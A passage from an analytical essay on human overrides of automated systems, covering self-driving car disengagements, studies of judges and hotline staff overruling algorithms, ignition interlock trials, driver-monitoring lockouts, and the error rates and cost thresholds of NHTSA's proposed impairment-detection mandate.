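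In June 2018, another Waymo test driver reportedly switched off the automation without meaning to. Waymo confirmed only that the driver disengaged the system and let the car drift out of its lane, in a statement quoted in Leftlane News' *Waymo driver falls asleep, crashes car* (2018). Unnamed sources told the news site The Information that the driver had dozed off after about an hour on the road and ended the automated driving by accidentally pressing the accelerator. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June*, the driver didn't respond to the car's warnings, and the car hit the barrier area in the middle of the motorway.

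The car's design seems partly at fault, though Leftlane News blames only the driver. The car gave up control because it treated a slip of the sleeping driver's foot as a deliberate takeover. There are good reasons for a test car to yield at a touch while its software is unfinished, but requiring a second action to confirm the takeover, or some other check that the input was deliberate, would probably have kept this one in its lane.

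Two crashes can't show whether overrides help on average. When a test driver takes over and prevents a crash, there is no collision report or news story, so the published cases are bound to make human intervention look worse than it is.

### Overrides at a desk

Courts and child-protection offices keep better records. Their staff make thousands of decisions with advice from an algorithm and can reject that advice. Studies of these decisions test whether ordinary, presumably sober people know when to overrule a machine, though they don't measure whether anyone was tired or drunk.

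In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared American judges with an algorithm. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, and the algorithm recommended release or detention based on the predicted risk of misconduct, such as failing to appear in court. When a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have appeared. Because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the economists could estimate these missing outcomes and compare each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate.

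One study found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and to be less swayed by striking events.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A computer program used public records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time, a technical fault made it show the wrong scores, and nobody had told the staff. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even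 when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

This shows that people can notice a machine's mistakes without anyone pointing them out. It doesn't prove that the staff's decisions protected more children, because the researchers judged those decisions against the corrected score, which can also be wrong.

The two results can be reconciled because the judges and the hotline staff faced different tasks. The judges were overruling an algorithm that worked as intended, so to improve on it they had to predict human behaviour better than a statistical model could, which most people can't do. The hotline staff were dealing with a program that had gone wrong, and they had information it lacked because they had heard what the caller said. They could recognise an absurdly low score for an alarming call without being good at statistics.

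The same distinction applies to the cars and the payments agent. In October 2018, the test driver had less information than the car, having missed a motorcycle that its sensors were tracking. A driver who feels a wheel coming loose has information that the car lacks. If the payments operator stops the batch because a supplier called her that afternoon about a disputed invoice, her order contains information that the agent lacks, even if she has been awake for two days. If she stops it because she has a bad feeling about the totals, she is in the same position as the judges.

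An impaired person may still know something the AI system doesn't. Alcohol and lack of sleep make people worse at steering and probably at weighing evidence, but they don't erase what a person has seen or heard. This strengthens the case for treating an attempt to stop the system more leniently than an attempt to take over.

There is less evidence about current AI agents, and much of it measures how often people override them without assessing whether they were right to. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The experienced users were also about twice as likely to let it work without approving each step. Apparently people learn to stop checking everything and to step in when something looks wrong. That sounds sensible, but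 the figures don't show how often the agent would have been fine if they had left it alone.

### Comparing the same case with and without the override

To find out whether an override helped, researchers have to compare what happened after the person intervened with what would have happened otherwise. They can't observe the second outcome, so they have to estimate it.

Human decisions to stop a software agent are fairly easy to check. When an operator stops a payments agent partway through a batch of 200 payments, the firm could let a copy of the agent finish the batch in a test environment where no money moves, then check a month later which payments turned out to be wrong. Over a few hundred such stops, the firm would learn how often its staff are right, and it could look separately at stops ordered by people who had been awake for sixteen hours.

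For cars, the practical way to judge a takeover is Waymo's method of simulating what would have happened without it. To be convincing, the simulations would have to be run by someone other than the manufacturer, under several assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. They would have to cover every takeover, including the many after which nothing happened, and the records would need to include the driver's condition. Cases involving very drunk people would have to come from those who took charge of a car on their own, because researchers can't ethically put them in charge of one on public roads.

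If such records showed that 1,000 takeovers by drunk drivers had prevented 6 crashes and caused 30, locking the wheel would avoid a net 24 crashes. But if those takeovers had prevented 6 crashes and caused 5, the lock would result in one more crash, even if the drunk drivers were slower and less steady than sober ones on every measure in the simulator.

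## What interlock and lockout programmes have achieved

The ignition interlock, a breath tester wired to a car's starter, is the closest thing to a long trial of a locked steering wheel. American courts and licensing agencies have used interlocks for decades on people convicted of drunk driving, and two randomised trials in Maryland have tested them. An interlock stops a driver from starting a parked car, not from taking over a moving one, but interlock programmes still show how far a machine can keep drunk people from driving.

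### From a breath to a locked starter

The driver blows into a handset, the device estimates blood alcohol from the breath, and the car starts only if the result is below a set limit. The limit is usually between 0.02% and 0.04%, according to the Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, a summary by a panel that advises on American public health. The usual legal limit for driving is 0.08%.

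Early interlock designers tried to test the driver's ability rather than measure alcohol. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) describes one prototype, the Quick Key, which measured reaction time. People's reactions vary so much that it raised many false alarms, and later designers turned to measuring alcohol. The first interlock with a breath test appeared in 1970. A breath test is more consistent, but it detects only alcohol, so a sober driver who had been awake for two days would pass it.

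The obvious way round an interlock is to have a sober friend blow into it. Devices from the 1990s onwards made this harder by requiring the user to hum while blowing, which takes practice, and by detecting filtered air and breaths that are too short. Many now photograph the person taking the test and require random retests while the engine is running, so that a driver can't pass once and then drink on the way.

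A data log records the time and result of every test, any attempt to start the car without one, and how much the engine runs. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, points out that the record of engine use can reveal that a driver has left the car parked and is using another. The driver typically has to bring the car in every 30 days so that a technician can download the log.

The tests on the road are the only part of the system that deals with a moving car. A driver who fails or skips one keeps control, because cutting the engine in traffic could cause a crash. The device records the failure, and many models sound the horn or flash the lights until the driver stops. Drivers have several minutes to pull over before taking the test, according to Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*. Some take it while driving anyway, and the distraction can create some of the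 danger the test is meant to prevent. The New York Times reported in 2019 that people had crashed while blowing into the handset.

Even the interlock's designers let a driver who appears to be drunk keep control of a moving car, because an ordinary car has nobody else to drive it. An automated car can drive itself, which is the main reason a takeover lock might work where an engine cut-off wouldn't.

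### Two trials in Maryland

The most reliable evidence comes from *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999), which followed 1,387 drivers with several alcohol offences. All had lost their licences and then satisfied a board of doctors that they had recovered enough to drive. Maryland randomly assigned 698 to a year in which they could drive only cars with an interlock. The other 689 got the usual conditions, which mostly meant reporting to a probation monitor.

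In that year, 17 people in the interlock group (2.4%) committed another alcohol offence, compared with 46 in the other group (6.7%). The following year, after most of the devices had been removed, 3.5% of the interlock group and 2.6% of the other group did so, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial tested an order to use an interlock, and many people didn't fully obey it. Only 57% of the interlock group had the device fitted, and another 7% had it for part of the year. A further 23% signed a promise not to drive a car without one, and 14% never complied and stayed suspended. Beck and colleagues compared people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied, which keeps the comparison fair but may understate the effect of having the device. However, 10 of the 17 people who reoffended had had an interlock installed. An interlock can't stop its owner from borrowing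 another car, and people could trick the older models.

Maryland then ran a larger trial, with 1,927 drivers, a two-year interlock requirement and two further years of follow-up. *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions* (Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues, 2010) found that the risk of another offence was 36% lower while the requirement lasted, compared with 64% lower in the first trial. The paper mainly blames the state's licensing agency for the smaller benefit. The agency's interlock staff had changed completely since the first trial, and hardly anyone enforced the rules. Drivers disconnected their devices or repeatedly failed tests without penalty, and the agency sent them letters of congratulation at the end of the two years.

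If that explanation is right, a good part of the effect in the first trial came from people reading the logs and acting on them. The same presumably applies to any fitness check that leaves a record, so a firm whose payments agent logs every doubtful order would gain little from the log if no one read it.

Unlike any earlier study, the second trial also found a benefit that lasted after the requirement ended. Rauch and colleagues suggest that two years of failed starts may have taught people to expect that they couldn't drink and drive, which one year had not done.

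### What happens when the device comes out

Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, including the first Maryland trial. In the 13 that separately reported re-arrests while interlocks were installed, the median reduction was 67%. After the devices were removed, drivers were re-arrested about as often as similar offenders who had never had one.

Most of these studies compared offenders who had an interlock with offenders whose licences were suspended, and the offenders had often chosen between the two. The interlock users tended to be older and better paid, though some groups also had worse records. Elder and colleagues think these differences distorted the results only a little. The randomised trial had a similar result, and interlock users' re-arrest rate rose sharply after the device was removed.

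A Dutch programme got better long-term results. From 2011 it required at least two years with an interlock and added close monitoring, individual feedback and classes. Blom's thesis, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Alcohol Ignition Interlock Program* (completed February 2026), reports that reoffending was about ten times higher among people who had chosen a five-year suspension instead. For the period after the programme, Blom compares participants with similar offenders who received only criminal penalties. An earlier Dutch government study, summarised in ETSC's *Dutch study confirms effectiveness of alcohol interlock programmes* (2020), found that 4% of participants and 8% of a control group were reconvicted within two years.

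| Evaluation | Reoffending while the interlock was required or fitted | Reoffending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, randomised | 64% lower | No clear difference |
| Rauch and colleagues, randomised | 36% lower | 26% lower |
| Elder and colleagues, review | 67% lower (median) | Close to the comparison groups |
| Blom, matched groups | About 90% lower than with suspension | More than 50% lower |

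The Netherlands ended its interlock programme in 2016 because of legal objections that it was disproportionate and punished people twice for one offence. Nobody had yet properly evaluated whether it worked.

The loss of the effect after removal matters less to someone designing a takeover lock than to a court, which hopes to change an offender's behaviour for years. A locked wheel only has to work while the man is drunk, and the studies suggest that a physical lock does this fairly well as long as it is in place.

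### Arrests, crashes and deaths

All these figures count arrests or convictions, which are a poor measure of drunk driving. Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a person drives drunk at least 200 times for each arrest, and Voas and Fisher (2001), in *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, give a range of 300 to 2,000. A fall in arrests is still good evidence of a fall in drunk driving if the police are equally likely to catch both groups, but it doesn't show whether the roads are safer.

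The crash figures are less encouraging. In a Quebec study that Elder and colleagues reviewed, first-time offenders with interlocks had about three and a half times as many crashes of all kinds as suspended drivers, and repeat offenders about twice as many. Their single-vehicle crashes at night, a rough measure of drunk crashes, were not clearly higher or lower. In California, interlock users had 84% more crashes than the comparison group, though no more than the average Californian driver. Interlock users probably crash more because they may legally drive, so they drive more.

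A fitness check can therefore increase the total number of crashes if it replaces a stricter rule. Supporters of interlocks answer that the stricter rule mostly fails to keep drivers off the road, since as many as 75% of those suspended for drunk driving keep driving, according to Voas and Fisher.

The newest evaluation uses a change in California's rules. In 2019 the state made interlocks compulsory for repeat offenders and for anyone whose drunk driving had injured someone. At about the same time, a pilot scheme that had covered every offender in four counties expired. Installations fell in those four counties and rose in the other 54. In *Preventing Driving Under the Influence (DUI)*, Hedin, Raphael and Shem Tov (2026) compared how reoffending changed in the two groups. The gap in installation rates shifted by about 25 percentage points, so they scaled up the change in reoffending to estimate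 the effect of installing a device on one driver. They estimate that it cuts the chance of a new drunk-driving arrest by 17%, of an alcohol-related crash by 25% and of an alcohol-related crash with injuries by 17%.

These effects are much smaller than those in the older studies, and more believable for an ordinary state programme with patchy compliance. By contrast, two earlier evaluations of the four-county pilot, which Hedin and colleagues describe, found no fall in overall drunk-driving convictions, even though installations rose a lot. The new estimates exclude crashes without alcohol, so they don't show whether interlock users crash more in total.

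### Can a few devices save so many lives?

The most quoted figures come from comparisons between states. *Impact of state ignition interlock laws on alcohol-involved crash deaths* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) compared 18 states that had made interlocks compulsory for everyone convicted of drunk driving with 32 that had not. After adjustment, the states with this requirement had 4.7 alcohol-related crash deaths per 100,000 people a year and the others had 5.5, a difference of 0.8, or 15%. The estimate is imprecise, and *Motor Vehicle Safety* (Kazaleh, Meschia and Crandall, 2025) gives a range of 0.1 to 1.5 deaths for the difference.

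Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes*, compared the number of drivers with a blood alcohol level at or above 0.08% in fatal crashes from 2001 to 2019 with the number of drivers in fatal crashes that involved no impaired driver. Safer cars, cheaper petrol or a recession should affect both counts, while an interlock law should mainly affect the first. States with laws covering all offenders had 26% fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes than states with no such law. Laws covering repeat offenders and those caught with very high readings were associated with a 20% reduction, and laws covering only repeat offenders with a 9% reduction.

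The two studies disagree less than their results of 15% and 26% suggest, because Kaufman and Wiebe's comparison group included states with narrower laws. Based on Teoh and colleagues' figures, extending a law from repeat offenders and those with high alcohol readings to all offenders reduces the number of impaired drivers by a further 7% or 8%.

But 26% looks too large for the devices alone to explain. Voas and Fisher report that only about 11% of drinking drivers in fatal crashes had a drunk-driving conviction in the previous three years. An interlock typically stays in a car for about six months. Even a perfect device in every recent offender's car could not prevent a quarter of these crashes.

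Teoh and colleagues suggest that the laws also deter people who have never been caught, since an interlock is expensive and embarrassing. That may explain part of the effect, but states that pass strict interlock laws may also be getting tougher on drunk driving in ways the study didn't measure, such as more police checks. Either way, the state comparisons are weak evidence about what happens when an interlock stops a drunk person from starting a car, because most of the people who seem to have changed their behaviour never used one.

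### Why so few offenders have one

The median participation rate in the programmes that Elder and colleagues reviewed was 13%. If 13% of offenders have a device that cuts their re-arrests by 67%, re-arrests among all offenders fall by only about 9%, assuming participants are otherwise typical.

Offenders avoid interlocks mostly by never having one fitted. Given a choice between an interlock and a suspended licence, fewer than 10% chose the interlock, and many of the rest presumably drove illegally. Others tell the court they have no car. In Washington State, tougher laws led to more installations and less reoffending, but IIHS's *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives* reports that more charges were also reduced to lesser offences that don't require the device. Far more offenders, about two thirds, chose the interlock when a court made electronically monitored house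 arrest the alternative.

According to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, people with an alcohol interlock can cope by drinking less, driving less, or keeping the two apart. It suggests that most will try the last because it disturbs their habits least. That is fine from a safety point of view, and it is what the designers hoped for.

The most publicised figures count blocked starts. *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), reports that the devices blocked more than 336,000 attempts to start a car in 2025 at alcohol readings of 0.08% or above. MADD campaigns for interlock laws, and it compiled the number from the companies that make and service the devices. The number of blocked starts can exceed the number of drunk journeys prevented, because one person may blow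 three times in an evening and another may take his wife's car instead.

MADD's *Drunk Driving Attempts Stopped by an Ignition Interlock in 2024* (2026) reports nearly 3 million blocked starts that year, of which 379,020 were at 0.08% or above. So in about 87% of cases, the driver was under the limit that applies to other drivers in nearly all of the country. Convicted drivers put up with this because the alternative is usually worse. A driver with no convictions who couldn't start his own car after one glass of wine would be much angrier.

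### The seat belts that stopped cars from starting

To meet a federal safety standard, American carmakers fitted nearly all 1974 models with an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The seat sensor couldn't distinguish a passenger from a dog or a heavy bag of groceries, so shoppers had to buckle in their groceries to start the car.

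The interlock increased seat belt use. Leon Robertson, then at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, observed drivers on the road and found that about 59% of those in interlock cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in the previous year's cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. Some unbelted drivers in interlock cars had disconnected the wiring or paid a mechanic to do it, and others could unbuckle once the engine was running.

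Angry owners complained to Congress, which in October 1974 barred regulators from requiring the interlock or a warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. The backlash against the interlock therefore also set back a milder measure for decades, as Congress did not lift the limit on buzzers until 2012.

The seat-belt interlock had several weaknesses. It affected every driver on every trip, including careful ones moving a car across a driveway. Cars refused to start for reasons that drivers could see were bad. The interlock also mainly protected the person it annoyed, so owners could argue, as drunk drivers can't, that the risk was their own business. The precedent matters again because a 2021 law directs regulators to require impairment detection in all new cars.

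Gentler seat-belt systems have done better. On some newer General Motors cars, a feature keeps an unbelted driver from shifting out of park, but only for about 20 seconds. The Insurance Institute later tested drivers who didn't always buckle up and found that persistent chimes raised their belt use by about a third, roughly as much as an interlock that limited the car's speed. If a reminder works as well as a lock, it is usually the better choice, because a faulty sensor won't strand anyone. Reminders wouldn't help with drunk driving, though, because a drunk driver can't fix the problem in seconds as an unbelted driver can.

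### When the machine withdraws its help

Some cars that steer under a driver's supervision lock drivers out of automated steering if they stop watching the road. This returns control to the human, whereas locking a drunk driver's wheel takes it away.

In December 2023, Tesla tightened the lockout for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in a recall of about two million cars in the United States. If a driver ignores a series of warnings, the car disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip. After five such lockouts, the driver loses the feature for about a week. Taking over voluntarily doesn't count towards the five. This matters because the system depends on drivers taking over, and a penalty would discourage them from doing so.

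General Motors' Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped roads, tracks the driver's head and eyes with a camera. Its warnings escalate from a flashing light on the steering wheel to sounds or a vibrating seat and then a spoken command. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help. The driver can't use Super Cruise again until they restart the car.

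When the driver is asleep or ill, stopping the car is better than withdrawing driver assistance. But a driver who nods off and wakes at the last warning still has to drive home without it, because the engineers designed the penalty for people who could pay attention if they wanted to.

The penalty seems mild for a driver who simply doesn't bother to watch the road. The Insurance Institute reported in 2024 that it had found no clear evidence that this kind of automation prevents crashes, so a driver who loses it for a week probably loses comfort rather than safety. It is less certain whether the threat makes people watch the road. In a 2022 survey by the Institute, about 40% of regular users of Autopilot and Super Cruise said the system had switched off while they were driving and would not turn back on. Many of the same users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

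Another study by the Institute followed 14 new Autopilot users for about a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings. In about half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The drivers soon learned how to respond, and warnings escalated less often after the first week. But drivers looked away and did other things more often just before and after a warning.

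People who have to satisfy a crude check many times a day get very good at it, and some use a device to do it for them. One company sold a weight that clipped to a Tesla's steering wheel and imitated the pull of a hand, until NHTSA ordered it to stop in 2018. A camera is harder to fool. Even so, when the Institute rated the safeguards of 14 systems in March 2024, it judged 11 poor, one acceptable, and two, including Super Cruise, in between.

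NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether Tesla's recall had worked, after further crashes in updated cars. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A manufacturer that wants to sell a convenience feature has reasons to keep its lockout mild, and regulators should bear this in mind if they let manufacturers set the threshold for refusing a driver control of the car.

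### Guards that get in the way of the work

Factories have the longest experience of people defeating locks. A machine guard is a barrier around moving parts, often with an interlock that stops the machine when somebody opens the guard. In 2006 the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers reported that about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed permanently or from time to time. The figure comes from estimates by surveyed people who worked with the machines, and inspectors might have found a different number, but it seems unlikely that so many people would invent a practice that reflects badly on their own workplaces.

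The workers who bypass guards are mostly sober, trained and authorised, and they know what the guard is for. They bypass it to clear a jam, adjust a tool or see what the machine is doing, because the design gives them no convenient way to do these jobs with the guard closed. Bypassing saves a few minutes several times a shift and rarely causes an accident, and employers sometimes tolerate it because it speeds up production.

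ISO 14119, the international standard for guard interlocks, tells designers to consider why somebody would want to defeat the device as well as how. They are supposed to check whether each task, including setting up and cleaning, would be easier without the guard. If it would, they should change the machine so that the worker can do the job without tampering, for example by adding a slow mode with an enabling switch. After that, they should consider switches that are harder to defeat.

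The same thing could easily happen at the payments operator's firm if it required a colleague's approval for every new payee. Staff will probably follow the rule if they add one payee a week, but if they add thirty a day, somebody will soon approve them without looking, or two people will share a password. The check will then be worthless on the night the exhausted operator receives the fraudulent email. The firm could limit the rule to large sums.

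A locked steering wheel does fairly well on this test. A drunk man usually gains nothing by defeating the lock, since the car is taking him home anyway, and a sober owner would never notice it if the sensor were accurate. But he has a reason to tamper with it if the car often strands him partway or stops a hundred metres short of his door. After this has happened twice, he may have a mechanic disconnect the lock while he is sober, and then it won't be there to stop him when he is drunk and grabs the wheel at 100 km/h.

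## How often a fitness check is wrong, and what the errors cost

Sober drivers will accept a car that can refuse to let them drive only if it hardly ever does so by mistake. In 2021, the US Congress ordered a rule requiring a fitness check in every new passenger car. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by NHTSA, the road safety regulator, explains why the rule still doesn't exist. It also contains enough figures for a rough estimate of how often the check would be wrong.

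### What the 2021 law requires

The law gave NHTSA until November 2024 to issue a standard. A car could comply by monitoring how the person drives to identify whether they may be impaired, by detecting a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or both. It would have to do so "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car, so a handset that the driver blows into wouldn't count. On detecting impairment, the car would have to "prevent or limit" its own operation, so the law might allow a speed cap instead of a locked starter.

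This check would mainly decide who may drive an ordinary car, but a lock that stops unfit people from taking over an automated car would probably use the same sensors and make the same kinds of mistake.

Congress allowed an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, if a standard couldn't meet the general requirements for vehicle safety rules. One requirement is objectivity, which means that a manufacturer must know for certain, when it certifies a car, whether the car will pass NHTSA's tests. Drunk volunteers breathe too differently from one another to provide a consistent test, so NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's exhalation. The agency is exploring an equivalent for touch sensors, but no production car yet has a breath or touch sensor it could use for the research.

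### Breath, touch and cameras

Since 2008, NHTSA and the car industry have been developing a breath sensor, which analyses the driver's breath, and a touch sensor, which shines light into the skin to estimate the alcohol in the tissue. In July 2023, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* gave 2024 as the target for the specification of a mass-production breath sensor and 2025 for that of a touch sensor. By February 2026, neither sensor was ready for cars sold to the public. Several states have put a version of the breath sensor in official vehicles, but the driver has to breathe towards it deliberately.

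Cameras that watch the driver are already common in cars with driver assistance. Most look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness, and they are no substitute for a system that detects drunkenness. A camera system would have to infer drunkenness from eye movements, facial features and signs such as weaving in the lane, and NHTSA knew of only one announced effort to put such a system into production cars. *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026), from the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, lists both alcohol-impaired driving and the limitations of driver monitoring among the safety issues in the agency's investigation of Ford's partial automation.

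NHTSA considers current alcohol sensors too error-prone near the legal limit. It hasn't decided how accurate a sensor must be, but warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers who are stopped from driving and drunk drivers who aren't. It knows of no technology whose makers claim close to that accuracy.

### Where the mandate stands

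Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In January 2026, Representative Thomas Massie proposed an amendment to bar spending on the mandate. It failed 164 to 268, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House* reports that 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats voted against it.

The opponents did better in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a transport spending bill that would block money for the rule, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports. The committee's *H.R. 9170* (2026) would still let the Transportation Secretary study ways to prevent drunk driving, but not with remote controls or with devices that monitor "biometric, or behavioral data". Read literally, that rules out a camera pointed at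 the driver and probably a breath sensor.

MADD (2026) replied that the law does not authorise remote shutdown or access to drivers' data. It also cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year.

The June bill isn't law. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had not finished its annual spending bills by the end of November. A temporary measure funds the government until 11 December. So the mandate is still in force, but Fix (2026) reports in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* that NHTSA had not even proposed a rule by late October.

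### Why most refusals would be wrong

NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year in the United States. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 has a drunk driver.

Suppose every car had a detector that was right 99.9% of the time about drunk and sober drivers alike. It would stop nearly all of the 127 million drunk trips and miss about 127,000. It would also stop one in every thousand of the almost 227 billion sober trips, or about 227 million. Only about 36% of its 354 million refusals would be correct.

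That is far above NHTSA's own range, and the agency doesn't show its calculation. It may have been thinking of the first years of a mandate, when few cars would have the equipment. If a tenth of all trips were in equipped cars, there would be about 23 million errors.

The inputs are also rough, because the two estimates come from different years and drunk driving is hard to count. If there were twice as many drunk trips as estimated, about 53% of refusals would be correct. A single accuracy figure also leaves out how accuracy varies with the amount a driver has drunk. A sensor can presumably tell a driver who has drunk nothing from a very drunk one more easily than it can tell a blood alcohol level of 0.07% from 0.08%.

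The result is very different in a group where drunk driving is common. If drunk drivers make 2,000 of every 100,000 attempts to start a car (1 in 50), the same detector stops 1,998 of those attempts and 98 of the 98,000 by sober drivers, so about 95% of its refusals are correct.

| Detector's accuracy | Correct refusals, all American trips | Correct refusals, 1 attempt in 50 drunk |
|---|---|---|
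| 99% | 5% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 36% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 85% | 99.5% |

A detector that caught the same share of drunk trips could wrongly flag no more than one sober trip in 34,000 if it were to reach 95% among all drivers.

This is the main reason a device that works for convicted drunk drivers might be a bad idea for all drivers. Another is upkeep. Interlocks get regular servicing, but a passive sensor would have to stay accurate for the life of the car, through heat, spilt coffee and several owners.

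For a takeover lock, the relevant share is a third one, the share of drunk people among those who try to take the wheel from a working automated car. It could be high, because sober owners may have little reason to drive, and drunk owners use the car because they have been drinking. Nobody seems to have measured it.

### A rule for refusing

A refusal that is probably wrong can still be worth making if a wrong refusal would do little harm. Let *p* be the probability that the person is unfit, *C* the harm from a false refusal and *L* the harm from a false handover. For now, assume that correct refusals and correct handovers do no harm.

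Refusing is a mistake only if the person is fit, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Yielding is a mistake only if the person is unfit, so its expected cost is *pL*. Refusing is the better choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If refusing a fit person is as bad as handing control to an unfit one, the machine should refuse when the person is more likely unfit than fit. If handing control to an unfit person is 99 times as bad, the machine should refuse whenever the chance that the person is unfit is above 1%. Unlike the off-switch formula, this rule doesn't depend on whether the person's decision is good, and designers can work out the threshold before they sell the machine.

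NHTSA's figures give a rough value for *L*. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or above the legal limit. The agency puts the social cost of deaths from alcohol-related crashes that year at about $165 billion, or about $1,300 for each of the 127 million drunk trips. This is probably too low because it leaves out injuries and damage. On the other hand, deaths fell to 11,904 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026).

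If a sober driver who can't start the car pays $30 for a taxi, refusing is worthwhile when the chance that the driver is drunk is above 30/1,330, or about 2%. After a positive result from the 99.9% detector, that chance is 36%. Nearly two thirds of the refusals would be false, but refusing would still be worthwhile as long as the false refusals cost less than about $730 each on average.

This result is much more favorable to the mandate than the 36%, but it assumes that false refusals are little more than an inconvenience. A few would be disasters, such as one that stops a parent from driving a choking child to hospital. At NHTSA's value of $14.1 million per death, one death for roughly every 19,000 false refusals would cancel the benefit. The calculation also assumes that every drunk driver who fails the test stays off the road, but some would borrow another car.

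By the earlier calculation, the payments agent should nearly always obey an instruction to stop, but the rule gives a very different answer for an instruction to redirect money. Suppose that wrongly refusing a new payee costs £500 in late fees, and wrongly accepting one loses £80,000. The threshold for refusing then falls to 0.6%, which is so low that the firm might as well require a second signature every time.

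### When the machine is failing or cannot stop safely

The harm from a false refusal depends on what the machine does next. If a working automated car won't let a sober man take the wheel, he might miss his exit and lose five dollars' worth of time. If the car can't continue and can stop only in a live traffic lane, refusing him might kill him.

Refusing a fit person also costs more if the machine is failing, and the machine may not detect the failure. Suppose refusing costs $5 when the car is sound and $1 million when it has a dangerous fault. If one car in 10,000 has such a fault at any moment, the average cost of refusing is about $105 and the threshold is about 7%.

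But sober people are more likely to grab the wheel when something feels wrong, so faults will be more common among the cars they try to take over than among cars in general. If one sober attempt to take over in 100 is a response to a dangerous fault, the average cost of refusing rises to about $10,000.

This table applies the rule with *L* at $1,300 throughout. The values of *C* are invented.

| Situation | Cost of refusing a fit person | Refuse when *p* exceeds |
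|---|---|---|
| The car is sound and can drive its owner home | $5 | 0.4% |
| The car is parked and taxis are available | $30 | 2% |
| The car can stop only in a live traffic lane | $5,000 | 79% |
| One sober takeover in 100 is a response to a dangerous fault | $10,000 | 88% |

The range is too wide for one threshold to suit every situation. A car that locks its wheel on weak evidence that the driver is unfit during an ordinary drive should need very strong evidence once its diagnostics report a steering fault. The last row is the most troublesome for lock designers because it applies even when the diagnostics report no fault. Manufacturers would have to estimate that row's number from records of sober takeovers.

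### Emergencies

In an emergency, refusing even an unfit person does harm, which the rule has so far ignored. If *D* is that harm, the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *L* − *D*), and once *D* is as large as *L*, refusing doesn't make sense at any level of certainty.

A woman who has drunk three glasses of wine runs to her car to escape a violent partner. The sensor correctly detects that she is over the limit, but refusing to let her drive could be disastrous. The same is true for the man whose automated car has stopped in the path of a forest fire, and a more accurate sensor wouldn't help either of them.

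Critics of the mandate fear that a car could shut down in a dangerous situation because the driver blinked or swerved on ice, as Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024) describes. People in danger drive erratically, so a system that judges impairment from driving could make false refusals more often in emergencies, when each one does more harm.

If a fitness check stops someone from driving away from an attack, the usual solution would be an emergency release, but any drunk driver could use it too. A designer can discourage misuse. For example, the release could cap the car's speed, switch on the hazard lights and call the emergency services, none of which would deter someone fleeing an attack. An automated car offers a better option, since the person can tell it to drive them away.

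### People the detector gets wrong again and again

If a detector wrongly refuses one sober trip in a thousand, a driver who makes three trips a day would be wrongly refused about once a year. Most people could tolerate that. But errors don't fall evenly across drivers. If all of them fell on 1% of drivers, each of those drivers would be wrongly refused on one trip in ten, or about twice a week.

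A camera-based check might refuse a sober driver because it mistakes drooping eyelids, a tremor or the after-effects of a stroke for signs of drunkenness. A system that learned what sober faces look like mainly from younger drivers might misjudge older ones. Some breath sensors can mistake the acetone on the breath of a person with poorly controlled diabetes for alcohol. A passive breath sensor also has to distinguish the driver's breath from the passengers', so it could refuse a sober person who is driving drunk friends home.

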